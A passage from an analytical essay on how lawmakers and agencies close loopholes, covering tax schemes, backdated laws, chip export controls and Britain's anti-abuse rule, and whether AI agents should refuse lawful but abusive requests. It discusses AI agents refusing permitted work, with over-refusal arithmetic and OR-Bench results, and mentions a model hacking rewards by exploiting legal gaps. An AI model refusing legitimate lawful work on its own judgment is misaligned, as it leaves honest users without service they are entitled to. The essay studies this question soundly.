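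A duty to report harms the rule of law less than a refusal does. Reporting a scheme does not change whether it is lawful, so the taxpayer can go ahead and rely on the words of the statute. Devereux and colleagues still see some tension, because people may abandon a lawful plan if they fear that reporting it will attract an investigation.

### Patches that outlast one trick

A legislature can ban a particular trick or remove what makes it profitable. Suppose it amends the rules of the grant for small firms so that companies with the same owner count as one. The owner of the 90-person firm could then put the second company in his wife's name. If the rules instead count everyone who works in businesses under the same practical control, that would not help him. But the broader rule would also exclude a woman who runs three unrelated restaurants with 20 staff each, whom the legislature may have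 wanted to help.

British schemes that manufactured losses inside partnerships show how narrow patches fail. HMRC identified 82 variants. The first laws against them dealt with only one type, which used a tax relief for films. Later laws more broadly limited relief for people who were not active in the partnership's trade. After a change in March 2007, promoters moved on to schemes built on tax relief for interest payments. By 2012, the interest schemes had 900 users and put £1.1 billion of tax at risk, compared with 14,000 users and £3.5 billion for the partnership schemes. The language model in SocioHack also found ways around narrow patches, but for less and less reward.

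The National Audit Office reports that HMRC moved in some cases towards laws that state a principle covering a range of similar schemes. A broad principle is harder to get around but less predictable for the people who have to obey it. A legislature that writes enough such laws ends up with something close to a general anti-abuse doctrine.

Devereux and colleagues advise using patches sparingly. Each one makes the law longer and adds detailed provisions that advisers can exploit in new ways. A patch can also make similar schemes look lawful, because banning one may suggest that existing law allowed schemes of that kind. An agent that predicts court rulings might therefore reasonably treat a patch against one scheme as evidence that courts would uphold similar ones. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by stating that a patch only confirms existing law, though judges need not agree.

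### Attacking the draft first

Like Schneier, Blair-Stanek and colleagues want governments to test laws before enacting them. In 2022 they proposed software for this called Shelter Check, a name they reused three years later for their test of language models. Congressional staff would use the software to check tax bills before a vote, judges to check draft opinions, and the IRS to check its rulings.

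One of their examples begins with a 1974 IRS ruling on a company that issued its own shares in exchange for shares in another company. The ruling treated the shares received as having cost nothing. That normally hurts the taxpayer, because a lower cost means a larger taxable gain on a sale. But when a foreign subsidiary bought shares in a related American company, its parent owed tax based on what those shares had cost. The accounting firm PwC had clients' foreign subsidiaries give a new American company cash and some of their own shares in exchange for its shares. The ruling treated the new company's shares as having cost nothing, so the cash came to America untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. A tool that compared the draft ruling with existing law might have caught the problem 32 years earlier.

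Checking a new rule is much easier than checking all existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and cases, and each scheme combines two of them. Checking one new rule against the rest takes 100,000 comparisons. Checking all the existing ones against each other takes

100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 = 4,999,950,000 comparisons,

or about 50,000 times as many. Tax advisers can run the same quick check on a bill as soon as they can read it. The drafters' advantage is that they can fix what they find before anyone can use it, provided they run the check on the final text. Large tax bills often change in the last days before a vote, when staff have the least time to think, so a fast tool would be especially useful then.

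The tool would also raise false alarms. Blair-Stanek and colleagues accept this because they think tax lawyers are good at rejecting bad schemes but poor at foreseeing new ones. Fewer than a third of the schemes they got from o1-preview worked, but that rate would still be useful to a legislative drafter, who needs reliability less than an adviser does. A thousand hours of review at $1,000 an hour would cost $1 million, far less than the billions that the easement shelter put at risk.

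HMRC staff have tested draft tax laws for loopholes for years. In 2012, this was one of the jobs of its 85-person anti-avoidance group. It is unclear whether any legislature or tax authority now uses AI to look for loopholes in its own drafts. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and review laws, but reviewing a law does not necessarily mean looking for ways around it. HMRC uses payroll data to find schemes that promoters have hidden, according to its *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)*, but those schemes are already in use. Fratrič and colleagues intended their search program partly for policymakers, who could in principle change one provision and rerun the program to see whether the profitable structures disappear. The program is still a prototype that covers a few laws.

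### When a patch takes effect

The 2012 patch became law in July, four months after the minister's statement, but applied from the date of the statement. If it had applied only from July, anyone who heard the statement could have used the scheme in the meantime, and AI agents would make such a rush much bigger. Backdating the patch did not undo the earlier harm. HMRC thought that tens of millions of pounds of tax was at risk from use before it learned of the scheme, so closing the loophole took more than eight days from first use.

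A law that takes effect from the date of its announcement is slightly retrospective, because someone who read only the statute book in April 2012 would have found no ban. But the announcement was public, and people could avoid the new tax by not using the scheme. The practice also depends on a government that can usually get its bills passed, as British governments can. In America, Congress dropped the backdating from the easement cap.

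Four years earlier, the British government had gone much further. In June 2001, Robert Huitson, an electrical contractor, joined an offshore scheme that relied on the tax treaty between Britain and the Isle of Man. He paid the equivalent of 3.5 percent tax on his income, and HMRC knew about the scheme, according to the Tax Advice Network's *Retrospective tax avoidance legislation* (2010). A 1987 law already stopped British partners in foreign firms from using such treaties to avoid tax. The scheme got around the word "partner" by making the trustees of an offshore trust the partners and passing the income to the contractor through the trust.

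Section 58 of the Finance Act 2008 closed the gap by covering anyone entitled to a share of the firm's income. It dealt well with the mechanism, but Parliament declared that it had always been the law, so Huitson faced a bill of over £100,000 for past years. His lawyer told the High Court that the change affected 2,500 people and £300 million. Tax Research UK's *High Court gives green light for offshore tax clawback* (2010), citing *The Times*, reports that 57 users said they could not pay even if they sold everything they owned.

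Huitson argued that the backdating violated his right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. Parker (2010), the High Court judge, rejected the claim. According to Tax Journal's *Application for judicial review of legislation*, he held that Parliament could strike a "fair balance" between people who had paid tax on their earnings in the normal way and those who had used artificial arrangements to avoid it. The Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in July 2011. American courts also allow some backdating. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax amendment backdated by a little over a year, which it called a modest period.

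The British courts decided that Parliament had acted within its wide discretion, which is a different question from whether people could have planned around the law. Anyone paying 3.5 percent tax should have expected HMRC to object, but expecting a court case about what the 1987 law meant is different from expecting Parliament to rewrite that law for the previous seven years. Tax Journal notes that since at least 2006, about five years after Huitson began using his scheme, HMRC's guidance on disclosure had warned that Parliament might act retrospectively against a disclosed scheme.

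Opponents of the law accepted the patch but wanted it to apply only from 12 March 2008, when the government announced it. No To Retro Tax's *About Section 58* cites the Rees Rules, a British convention on how far back tax laws may reach. A member of Parliament proposed an amendment with that date but withdrew it after the minister's reply, according to ContractorCalculator. In 2012 the government backdated another law, against a scheme used by the bank Barclays. A committee of MPs then asked the Treasury to publish criteria for such laws and explain how it would stop their use from gradually spreading, Tax Journal reports.

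Backdating is the most direct answer to the speed gap, because nobody has a reason to rush to use a loophole that Parliament can close for past years. It might also deter people from trying schemes that Parliament has not yet heard of, as *Double Tax Relief* (2008) suggests by calling section 58 HMRC's "nuclear option". But it gives promoters a reason to hide schemes instead of disclosing them. It also does worse than a purposive agent on one rule-of-law concern, advance warning. An agent that refuses tells the owner of the 90-person firm before he acts that he will have to find another way, whereas people caught by section 58 found out after they had spent the money. A legislature that wants the benefits of speed without catching people unawares should make each fix apply from the date of a precise public announcement and leave earlier cases to the courts.

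### Gaps that lawmakers keep

Some gaps survive because lawmakers choose to leave them or cannot agree to close them. A well-known American example is carried interest, the share of an investment fund's profits, often 20 percent, that its managers receive for running it. If a fund sells a company after five years for a $100 million profit, the managers may receive $20 million. They generally pay tax on it at the 20 percent rate for long-term investment gains, or $4 million, although they earned much of the money by working. At the 37 percent top rate on wages, they would owe $7.4 million. Both figures leave out smaller surcharges.

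Congress has debated the tax break for carried interest since 2007. The House passed bills to tax carried interest as ordinary income several times by 2010, but the Senate passed none of them. Both main presidential candidates in 2016 promised to end the tax break. The 2017 tax act kept it, but required the fund to hold an investment for more than three years, instead of one, to qualify. In 2022 Senator Sinema, who had reportedly also resisted the easement cap, had a tighter rule removed from a spending bill. President Trump called for an end to the tax break in early 2025, but the tax law he signed that July did not change it.

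People commonly call this a loophole, but under the definition used so far, a loophole has to defeat the law's purpose. In 2006 one could argue that this did, because managers were relying on general rules for partnerships that Congress had not written with them in mind. That is much harder to argue now, because since 2017 a manager who holds an investment for four years has been following a rule that Congress wrote for exactly this situation. If a purposive agent refused to set up the structure on the grounds that pay for work should be taxed at the rates for wages, it would be enforcing a view that Congress has repeatedly declined to adopt.

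Not every gap in a tax break that Congress has kept is deliberate, though. The 2017 act imposed the three-year rule but exempted interests held by a "corporation", and some managers hoped to avoid the rule by using S corporations, small companies whose profits count as their owners' income. The IRS announced in March 2018 that this would not work. A purposive agent would have had a good reason to refuse that plan, but a court-predicting agent could also have warned that it was risky.

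Inaction is weak evidence of what a legislature wants. A bill can fail because a majority opposes it, because one senator blocks it or because nobody gets round to it. In 2019, easement deductions and carried interest would have looked much alike to an agent, since members of both parties had criticised both and bills to close both had stalled. Three years later, Congress capped the deductions and left carried interest alone. An agent that had refused both in 2019 on the ground that they defeated Congress's purpose would have been right only about the deductions, and it could not have told the two apart by reading the statutes.

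Testing bills with AI could make the legislature's purpose clearer. If staff show lawmakers a gap the AI found and the lawmakers pass the bill unchanged, the gap is hard to call an oversight. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think a check of the 1997 Roth account law would have flagged the Benensons' plan, since the rules on export companies were already two decades old. Congress could then have barred the accounts from owning such companies or knowingly allowed it, and either choice would have settled the question on which the IRS and Judge Sutton disagreed 20 years later. The record would have to be public for courts and agents to use it, so it would also reveal every gap that Congress had left open, though anyone with a similar model could find most of them.

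## Closing loopholes by fast regulation

Legislatures leave much of a law's detail to government agencies, which can change their rules far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This suggests a second counter-reply to the speed argument. If agencies can close a loophole in weeks, AI agents don't need to guess at a law's purpose in the meantime. In November 2026, for example, an American agency released a rule against a workaround to its export controls and put it into force three days later, though the agency had known about the workaround for over three years.

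### Tools for acting quickly

American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, a procedure known as notice and comment. An **interim final rule** takes effect before the agency has taken comments. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on agency rulemaking, lets any agency do this for "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts read the phrase narrowly, and people the rule harms can ask a judge to strike it down, as Liberty Global did with the Treasury's regulation on foreign dividends.

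The act also exempts some subjects from notice and comment, including foreign affairs and government grants. If the grant for small firms were American, the grant office could probably announce within days that companies with a common owner count as one firm.

Tax officials can issue temporary regulations, which also take effect at once. The Treasury must publish the same text as a proposal for comment, and the temporary version expires after three years, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

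An agency can also issue a **notice that names a scheme**, as the IRS did with the easement deals in 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can go further by notifying a single company by letter that a particular product now needs an export licence. This takes about as long as drafting the letter, but other companies may not find out unless the recipient tells them.

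**Licensing by default** forbids an activity until an official approves it, so any delay holds up the applicant. A new medicine stays off the American market until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The grant office could likewise require approval for any applicant founded in the past year, and the owner of the 90-person firm would have to explain where his second company came from. An agency needs a statute that lets it demand licences, and rejected applicants can usually appeal within the agency and then to a court. But honest applicants have to wait too, and anyone looking for a loophole will also search for gaps in the definition of what needs a licence.

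The idea of automatic halts comes from stock exchanges. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. The exchanges write these rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them after public comment, so nobody has to make a decision in the middle of a panic. The rules halted trading on four days in March 2020.

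A grant office could copy this. Suppose the office in the earlier example, where split firms used up a $100 million fund, had a rule pausing all payments for 30 days once it had approved 500 applications in a week. If all the split firms applied in the first week, they would get at most 500 grants of $20,000, or $10 million, before someone looked into it. The pause would not close the loophole, and real small firms would have to wait for their money. But it would take effect as fast as the agents filed applications, and the office could publish the trigger years in advance.

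### Four years of chip controls

Export controls on AI chips are a good test of how quickly an agency can act, because the Bureau of Industry and Security faces very few procedural hurdles. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy*, cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as exempting it from notice and comment.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted sales of advanced chips to China by requiring exporters to apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS released the rule on 7 October, and the chip limits took effect on 21 October, before the public comment period closed on 12 December. BIS said it skipped the usual consultation because it urgently needed to counter China's actions.

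A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. Nvidia had some warning of the limits, because BIS had written to it about the A100 in August. By early November, less than three weeks after the limits took effect, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, calling the modified chip the H800.

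BIS released a revision on 17 October 2023, and six days later the government told Nvidia to comply immediately. The revision dropped the data exchange test and added one for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 needed a licence if their density was at least 1.6, and those just below 2,400 needed one if it was at least 3.2. About three weeks after the revision's release, reports appeared of the H20, a new Nvidia chip for China. It scored 2,368, with a density of about 2.9. It also had very fast memory, which the revision did not limit.

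Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the export limits to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia's H20 chip went on sale in early 2024. BIS did not require a licence for it until 9 April 2025, 16 months after her warning and under a different president. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, and Nvidia estimated that this would cost the company up to $5.5 billion.

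In July 2025 the government changed direction and told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States. The H200's processing score is more than six times the H20's.

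Meanwhile, Chinese companies could remotely use chips they were not allowed to buy, because the restrictions covered physical sales to China but not remote use (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). A commenter on the 2022 rule had pointed out this gap, and BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it was also concerned and was still considering what to do.

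The fix took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing score (roughly 760 H200s) to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule adds up linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips across several buildings. It also requires licences for sales to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

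The table shows how long each workaround lasted.

| Workaround | In use or known to BIS by | What ended it | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Revision of October 2023 | Just under a year |
| H800 | March 2023 | Revision of October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Letter of April 2025 | About 14 months |
| Renting chips in other countries | October 2023 | Rule of November 2026 | At least 3 years |

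The three chips stayed on sale for about 11 months on average. That is much shorter than the six years Congress needed for easements, but much longer than the 18 days required in the earlier illustration. If 1,000 new loopholes appeared each year and an agency took 11 months to close each one, about 900 would be open at any time.

Procedure explains very little of this delay, since BIS did not have to consult anyone. It had to choose how much trade to give up, and successive governments chose differently. The remote-access rule came only after a scandal. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive had stepped down days earlier, after reports of affairs with staff and with a business associate from the Chinese company Megaspeed. The associate had reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia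 and Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The power to act in three days matters most once officials have decided to act.

Whether the redesigned chips were loopholes is also debatable, and depends partly on the rule's aim. Any numerical limit permits whatever falls just below it, and BIS had said it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. The A800 was roughly what the rule was meant to allow if the aim was to slow China down while American companies kept selling, but it defeated the rule if the aim was to keep China from training advanced AI.

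### What slows other agencies down

Most agencies do not have BIS's exemption, and courts have recently become stricter with those that act as if they did. Mann Construction, a Michigan company, used an employee benefit trust to pay for life insurance for its two owners. A 2007 IRS notice required taxpayers to report similar arrangements. The company did not report its own, and the IRS fined it and the owners. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (March 2022), Judge Sutton, who also wrote the opinion in the Benensons' case, held that the notice was invalid, though the IRS had been using it for 14 years. The notice created a new duty backed by penalties, so the IRS should have consulted the public first, and Congress had not clearly excused it from doing so. The Tax Court followed the same reasoning eight months later when it set aside the easement notice.

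Such notices are also easier to challenge than they used to be. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Supreme Court let a tax adviser sue over a reporting notice without first violating it and paying a penalty. As a result, what was the IRS's quickest tool for naming a scheme now takes about as long as an ordinary regulation.

The required steps in an ordinary regulation take under five months. In GAO's random sample of ten proposed tax regulations, the median comment period was 61.5 days. White House officials, who review the more important tax rules, took a median of 34 days to review proposals and 21 to review final versions. With the 30 days before a rule takes effect, the total is about 147 days. The easement regulation took 22 months. Better staffing and software could therefore save much time, but even a perfectly efficient agency could not get an ordinary regulation through in 18 days.

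A large number of comments may lengthen the process. The Treasury and the IRS proposed 236 tax regulations between January 2017 and March 2026. Most attract few comments, and four of the ten in the sample drew five or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies drew 44,821, and one on tax credits for clean hydrogen drew 29,989. Some people who commented on digital assets said they had used AI to write their comments. AI makes duplicates harder to spot because it words the same point differently for each person, and officials must consider every distinct comment, even if AI wrote it.

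The IRS has no policy for handling mass or AI-written comments, and no AI tools for analysing them. Its software can find near-duplicates, but staff have used it on only about five regulations. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy. The Treasury disagreed, saying its flexible guidelines already reflect long experience with mass comments.

Officials told GAO that the tens of thousands of comments had not substantially changed their timetable for either rule, and that they had enough staff at the time. They finished the hydrogen rule in 13 months. But people who profit from a loophole have an obvious reason to flood the IRS with comments on a proposal to close it, and AI makes this almost free. 500,000 distinct comments would be harder to handle than 45,000, at least until the IRS decides whether it may lawfully use AI to read them.

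The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to close loopholes by reinterpreting old statutes. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Court ended this and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that reads a statute more broadly to close a loophole now has to persuade a court that its reading is the best one. In October 2025, a federal appeals court applied the new standard and ruled for the manufacturer 3M in a dispute with the IRS over royalties.

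The effect of *Loper Bright* looks modest so far. GAO cites a study of 122 appeals since the decision in which agencies won about 61 percent. Earlier studies, from the years when courts deferred to agencies, found win rates between 57 and 81 percent. The IRS won three of its five cases. These numbers leave out rules that agencies decided not to attempt, and the IRS has told its lawyers not to rely solely on ambiguity in a statute. That advice matters for loopholes because an ambiguous statute is often all an agency has to work with when a scheme is new.

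### Who answers for a fast rule

Fast rules do some of the same damage to the rule of law as purposive refusals. The remote-access rule took effect three days after its release. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, in January 2025 and announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). It did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. For part of that time, exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, until BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

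Commenters on the 2022 chip rule complained that small firms would stop lawful exports out of caution, and one said that BIS had not seemed ready to explain its own rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. That is a good reason to regulate chips quickly, but it is weak for most tax schemes because the government can collect the money later.

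Even a rushed rule has a published text, and people can get it changed. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and simplified its calculations in response to some of them. The Senate must confirm the Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for BIS. Congress can also cancel a rule, as it did with part of the digital-asset regulation in the spring of 2025, a few months after the Treasury had finished it.

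These safeguards are weakest for the agencies that act fastest. The 2018 export control law also exempts BIS from the usual route for challenging a rule in court, so companies can bring only narrow claims, such as that a rule violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a rule. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that before. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about the legal status of past data-centre deals are contestable, so some companies may have to defend conduct that they thought was lawful.

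A refusal by a private company's AI agent has even fewer safeguards. Suppose Nvidia's engineers had asked an agent in 2023 to help design the H20, and it had refused because the chip would defeat the purpose of the export controls. Nvidia would have had no rule to read, no comment period and no official to lobby. The agent would also have had to choose between BIS's two aims of holding China back and protecting trade. By January 2026 the government itself was willing to license exports of a much more powerful chip.

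The agent's refusal would have done Nvidia very little harm, because the company has plenty of engineers and could have used another model. A person who wilfully breaks export controls, however, can go to prison for up to 20 years. A mistaken rule therefore does more harm than one company's mistaken refusal. The rule is the less harmful mistake only when refusals become so common that users can't avoid them, which is also when refusals would prevent much harm.

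Agents that follow the law would also make fast rules work better. The easement promoters kept selling deals for years after the IRS named them. An agent could read a new rule on the morning it takes effect and comply at once, which would largely remove the delay in compliance. But it would obey a bad rule just as promptly. Congress could reduce that risk by extending the Treasury's three-year limit on temporary regulations to other agencies' interim rules, so that a hurried rule lapses unless the agency puts it through public consultation.

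## Limiting refusals to grave or clearly abusive schemes

Legislatures and agencies close some loopholes quickly, but neither does so reliably, and some damage is permanent before they act. A third counter-reply to the speed argument is therefore that an agent should be able to refuse a lawful request, but only if the scheme is grave or clearly abusive. For almost all requests, the agent would still respect rule-of-law concerns and follow its prediction of how courts would rule.

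"Grave" and "clearly abusive" are loose terms, and two developers could read them very differently. Four questions make them more definite:

1. How much harm would the scheme do to people who have no part in it?
2. Could a later change in the law undo the harm?
3. How plain is the purpose that the scheme defeats?
4. Would anyone take these steps if the gap did not exist?

A scheme is grave if it does a lot of harm that closing the loophole later can't undo. It is clearly abusive if it defeats what any informed reader would agree is the law's purpose, through steps that make sense only as a way to exploit the loophole.

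The policy becomes much broader if a scheme need only be grave or clearly abusive, rather than both. Selling cigarettes does grave harm, but it exploits no loophole, because legislatures deliberately allow it. A developer may have good moral reasons not to help a tobacco company, but the speed at which AI finds loopholes is not one of them. Meanwhile, many clearly abusive schemes are minor. After New York's Raines Law of 1896 limited Sunday drinking to hotels serving meals, saloons furnished ten bedrooms each, called themselves hotels and served the same sandwich to one customer after another. Few people would want software to refuse to help with that. Requiring a bad answer to all four questions keeps the policy close to its justification, which is that some harms are too serious to allow until lawmakers close the loophole.

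### Britain's test for clear abuse

Britain has applied a standard of this kind to tax since 2013. Its general anti-abuse rule, or GAAR, lets HMRC cancel the benefit of an arrangement even if it satisfies every specific rule. According to *Dirty dozen*, a guide from the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, a plan is a "tax arrangement" if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. It is "abusive" only if it also fails the "double reasonableness" test, meaning that carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

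Repeating "reasonable" sets a high bar for striking down a plan. Under a single test, a judge who thought the plan unreasonable would strike it down, but under the double test it stands if well-informed people could reasonably disagree. The Benensons' combination of an export company and retirement accounts would probably survive a test like this, since three American appeals courts allowed it.

Under the Finance Act 2013, judges consider whether a tax scheme's result fits the policy behind the rules, whether its steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether it is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. HMRC has to prove the abuse, so the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt.

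HMRC also has to consult the GAAR Advisory Panel, a group of outside tax specialists. Three members consider each case and normally give a reasoned opinion within 60 days of receiving all the material. HMRC can issue a provisional notice earlier, but it cannot issue a final one or impose penalties until the panel has given its opinion (Tax Journal, 2017). The opinion isn't binding, but according to the panel's terms of reference, a court must take it into account, along with any HMRC guidance the panel has approved (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2018).

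The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule came into force. It concerned a company that rewarded staff with gold bullion, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the panel sided with HMRC and called the arrangements "abnormal". Three more opinions followed by December, two of them on very similar bullion schemes, and the tax information service Ross Martin reports that all four went against the taxpayer. The panel also sided with HMRC in later opinions on schemes using second-hand bonds and gilt options. It gave an opinion on a scheme for disguising pay as recently as July 2026.

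A one-sided record doesn't prove that the panel is biased, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has good reason to send only blatant ones. But HMRC's commissioners also appoint the members, and HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can hide the taxpayer's identity, so some opinions may be missing. A bigger drawback for anyone copying the standard is that these opinions deal with schemes far over the line and give little guidance on where the line is. *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*, in the magazine Tax Adviser, suggests that a broader range of opinions would help people understand when the rule applies. HMRC's original guidance contained 41 worked examples, and Tax Journal (2013) asked how much certainty they gave someone whose plan was not among them.

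An agent dealing with British tax needs no special threshold for refusing, because the GAAR is already law and an agent that predicts court rulings would apply it. The rule is more useful as a model for fields that have no equivalent. An agent in those fields could borrow the wording of the test, but its users would still have no court to appeal to.

Developers could also copy some of the procedure by treating each new kind of purposive refusal as provisional, sending it to an outside panel, publishing the panel's reasons, and dropping the refusal unless the panel confirmed it within 60 days. No developer seems to have tried this.

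### Two schemes under the tests

The owner of the 90-person firm does badly on only one of the four questions. Nobody would put 45 employees into a second company with the same building and customers except to get under the limit. But his two grants cost the public $40,000, which the legislature can replace. The purpose of the 50-employee limit is also unclear, because it could have had several aims. An informed person could reasonably defend the split, so it would probably pass the double test as well. The agent should file the applications if it expects the courts to allow them.

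A second invented case leads to a different conclusion. A law requires a safety licence for any company that stores more than 10 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire. A dealer keeps 54 tonnes in a shed next to a housing estate. A licence would require him to install sprinklers, accept inspections and move the shed. He asks an agent to form six companies, sell nine tonnes to each and rent each a bay in the same shed. Courts have held that the limit applies to each company separately, so no licence would be needed.

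In 2013 about 30 tons of the same chemical exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people, a loss that no later amendment could undo. The purpose of the limit is clear, since a fire would set off the whole stock no matter who owned each bay. The six companies would share a manager and a forklift and would exist only to avoid the limit.

| Scheme | Harm to others | Can a later patch undo it? | Plain purpose? | Do the steps make sense without the gap? |
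|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the firm of 90 staff | $40,000 of public money | Largely | No | No |
| Splitting the fertiliser store | Possible deaths | No | Yes | No |
| Draining a wetland in seven plots | Loss of 60 hectares | No | Yes, if the law protects wetlands as a whole | No |

The fertiliser case may support the threshold less than it seems to, because an agent might refuse to help even without such a rule. If the shed exploded, a court would probably find the dealer negligent whatever the licensing law required, and he might face criminal charges. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose is supposed to respect basic tort and criminal law, so it might refuse to help with the shed without considering what the licence is for.

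General law of this kind covers many of the schemes that could kill people. The threshold matters more in cases like the wetland, where the damage is permanent but nobody is injured and the landowner is using his own property. Such cases are probably rare, which makes the policy easier to accept but limits how much harm it can prevent.

### The arithmetic of wrong refusals

A threshold also affects how many innocent users an agent turns away. As an illustration, an agent might receive a million requests, 1,000 of them abusive. A broad filter might catch 90 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly refuse 2 percent of the others, while a narrow one might catch only half of the abusive requests but wrongly refuse 0.01 percent of the others.

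| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive schemes stopped | 900 | 500 |
| False refusals | 19,980 | About 100 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 4 percent | 83 percent |

Honest requests outnumber abusive ones 999 to one, so about 22 of every 23 refusals by the broad filter would be wrong, even though the filter sounds accurate. Compared with the narrow filter, it would stop 400 more schemes but wrongly refuse 19,880 more honest requests, or about 50 for each extra scheme stopped.

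Whether the broad filter is worthwhile depends on how much money is lost to each kind of mistake. If every abusive request came from a split firm taking $40,000, stopping 400 more would save $16 million. An honest owner who gives up after a false refusal loses a $20,000 grant. The broad filter would then do more good than harm only if fewer than about one in 25 of the wrongly refused owners gave up. If 80 percent of the exploiters found another agent, the saving would fall to $3.2 million, and the filter would do more good than harm only if fewer than about one in 125 gave up.

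Refusing only grave schemes does not remove the problem of wrongful refusals, because grave schemes are rarer. If ten requests in a million are grave, and a narrow filter stops five of them but wrongly refuses about 100 people, only one refusal in 21 is correct. That may be worth it to prevent an explosion, since most of the 100 would lose only some time, but not to protect a grant. The case for a high threshold therefore depends on the size of the harm prevented, and a developer can't promise that most of its refusals will be right.

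Showing that a filter is this accurate would also take a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that the false-refusal rate is below 0.01 percent, a developer would need to test about 30,000 honest requests with no wrong refusals. If a lawyer took ten minutes to confirm that each request was honest, the checking would take 5,000 hours.

### Can models tell the difference?

No published test seems to measure both kinds of error on lawful but abusive requests. The nearest results suggest that 2025 models would have missed many of them. The model in SocioHack missed most of its own exploitative plans, and the leading models accepted at least a third of the broken tax strategies in the Shelter Check dataset as viable. These tests measured different skills, and newer models would very probably do better.

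People don't always agree on these questions either. To check the automatic judge in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, two annotators separately decided whether each of 100 plans exploited the gap that a particular amendment closed. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Judging whether a law's purpose is plain is surely harder. If people disagree this often, an agent could limit false refusals to one in 10,000 only by never refusing a request that informed people would argue about, which is roughly what the double reasonableness test requires.

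Research on excessive refusals has mostly looked at requests that sound dangerous. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are not, such as innocent questions containing violent words. Models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Abusive loophole requests pose the opposite difficulty because they often sound like ordinary business. A request to form six companies and sign six leases contains nothing a filter would flag, and thousands of honest customers ask for much the same thing. The agent has to connect the leases to the licence to see the problem.

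### Responses short of refusal

An agent that suspects a loophole has choices besides helping and refusing. It can explain the legal risk, for example by telling the owner of the 90-person firm how likely a court is to treat his two companies as one. It can also warn him about risks that a forecast of the court case leaves out, such as the legislature closing the loophole retroactively or a newspaper writing about him.

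The agent can advise the owner to write to the grant office before reorganising anything, disclose the plan and ask whether companies with a common owner may both apply. The office would then learn of the gap before anyone used it, without a slow process of detection. But an owner who expects the answer to be no has little reason to write, and an agent that wrote to the office without his permission would be betraying him.

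Finally, the agent can discuss the plan but decline to carry it out. The owner would keep his legal right to split the firm and would know what that involves, but he or his accountant would have to register the new company and move the contracts. This answers the speed argument more directly than refusing to discuss the plan, because thousands of firms could do this in a week only by using agents' cheap labour.

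These responses make errors much less harmful. If the broad filter triggered a warning instead of a refusal, 19,980 honest users would each spend about a minute reading a paragraph they didn't need, or 333 hours in total. A developer could therefore use the broad filter for warnings and the narrow one for refusals, and would still warn or refuse 900 of the 1,000 abusive users.

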